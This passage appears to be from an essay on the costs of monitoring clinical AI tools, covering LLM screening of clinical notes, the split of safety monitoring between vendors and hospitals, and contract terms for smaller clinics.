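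LLM reviewers are much cheaper than clinicians. Gallifant and colleagues' system costs about 2 cents per note, so a first pass over 390 notes would cost about $8. Clinicians could then read the notes the LLM flags and a random sample of the rest. If they read 100 notes in total, the cost of their time falls by about three-quarters, but the estimate of the error rate becomes less certain because it depends on how many errors the LLM missed.

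*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) assigns developers to track drift and product stability, and healthcare organisations to monitor safety in their own workflows. This division also makes financial sense. A vendor can test an update once for all its customers, so it should pay for that test and give them the results before the update goes live. The hospital has to do the local review because only it can see its patients' records and what its staff did.

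A vendor has little reason to look for faults that might reduce its sales, so hospitals shouldn't rely on its tests alone. Their contracts could require the vendor to report every model change, give them access to the logs and let them return to the old version. A two-doctor clinic has little power to demand such terms and can't spare 33 hours for review. A regional health service or a group of clinics would have to do the monitoring instead, and the vendor could reasonably fund it through a fee on each licence. If nobody will pay, the clinic should use the system only where a doctor checks every output anyway, and include the time for those checks when it budgets for the system.
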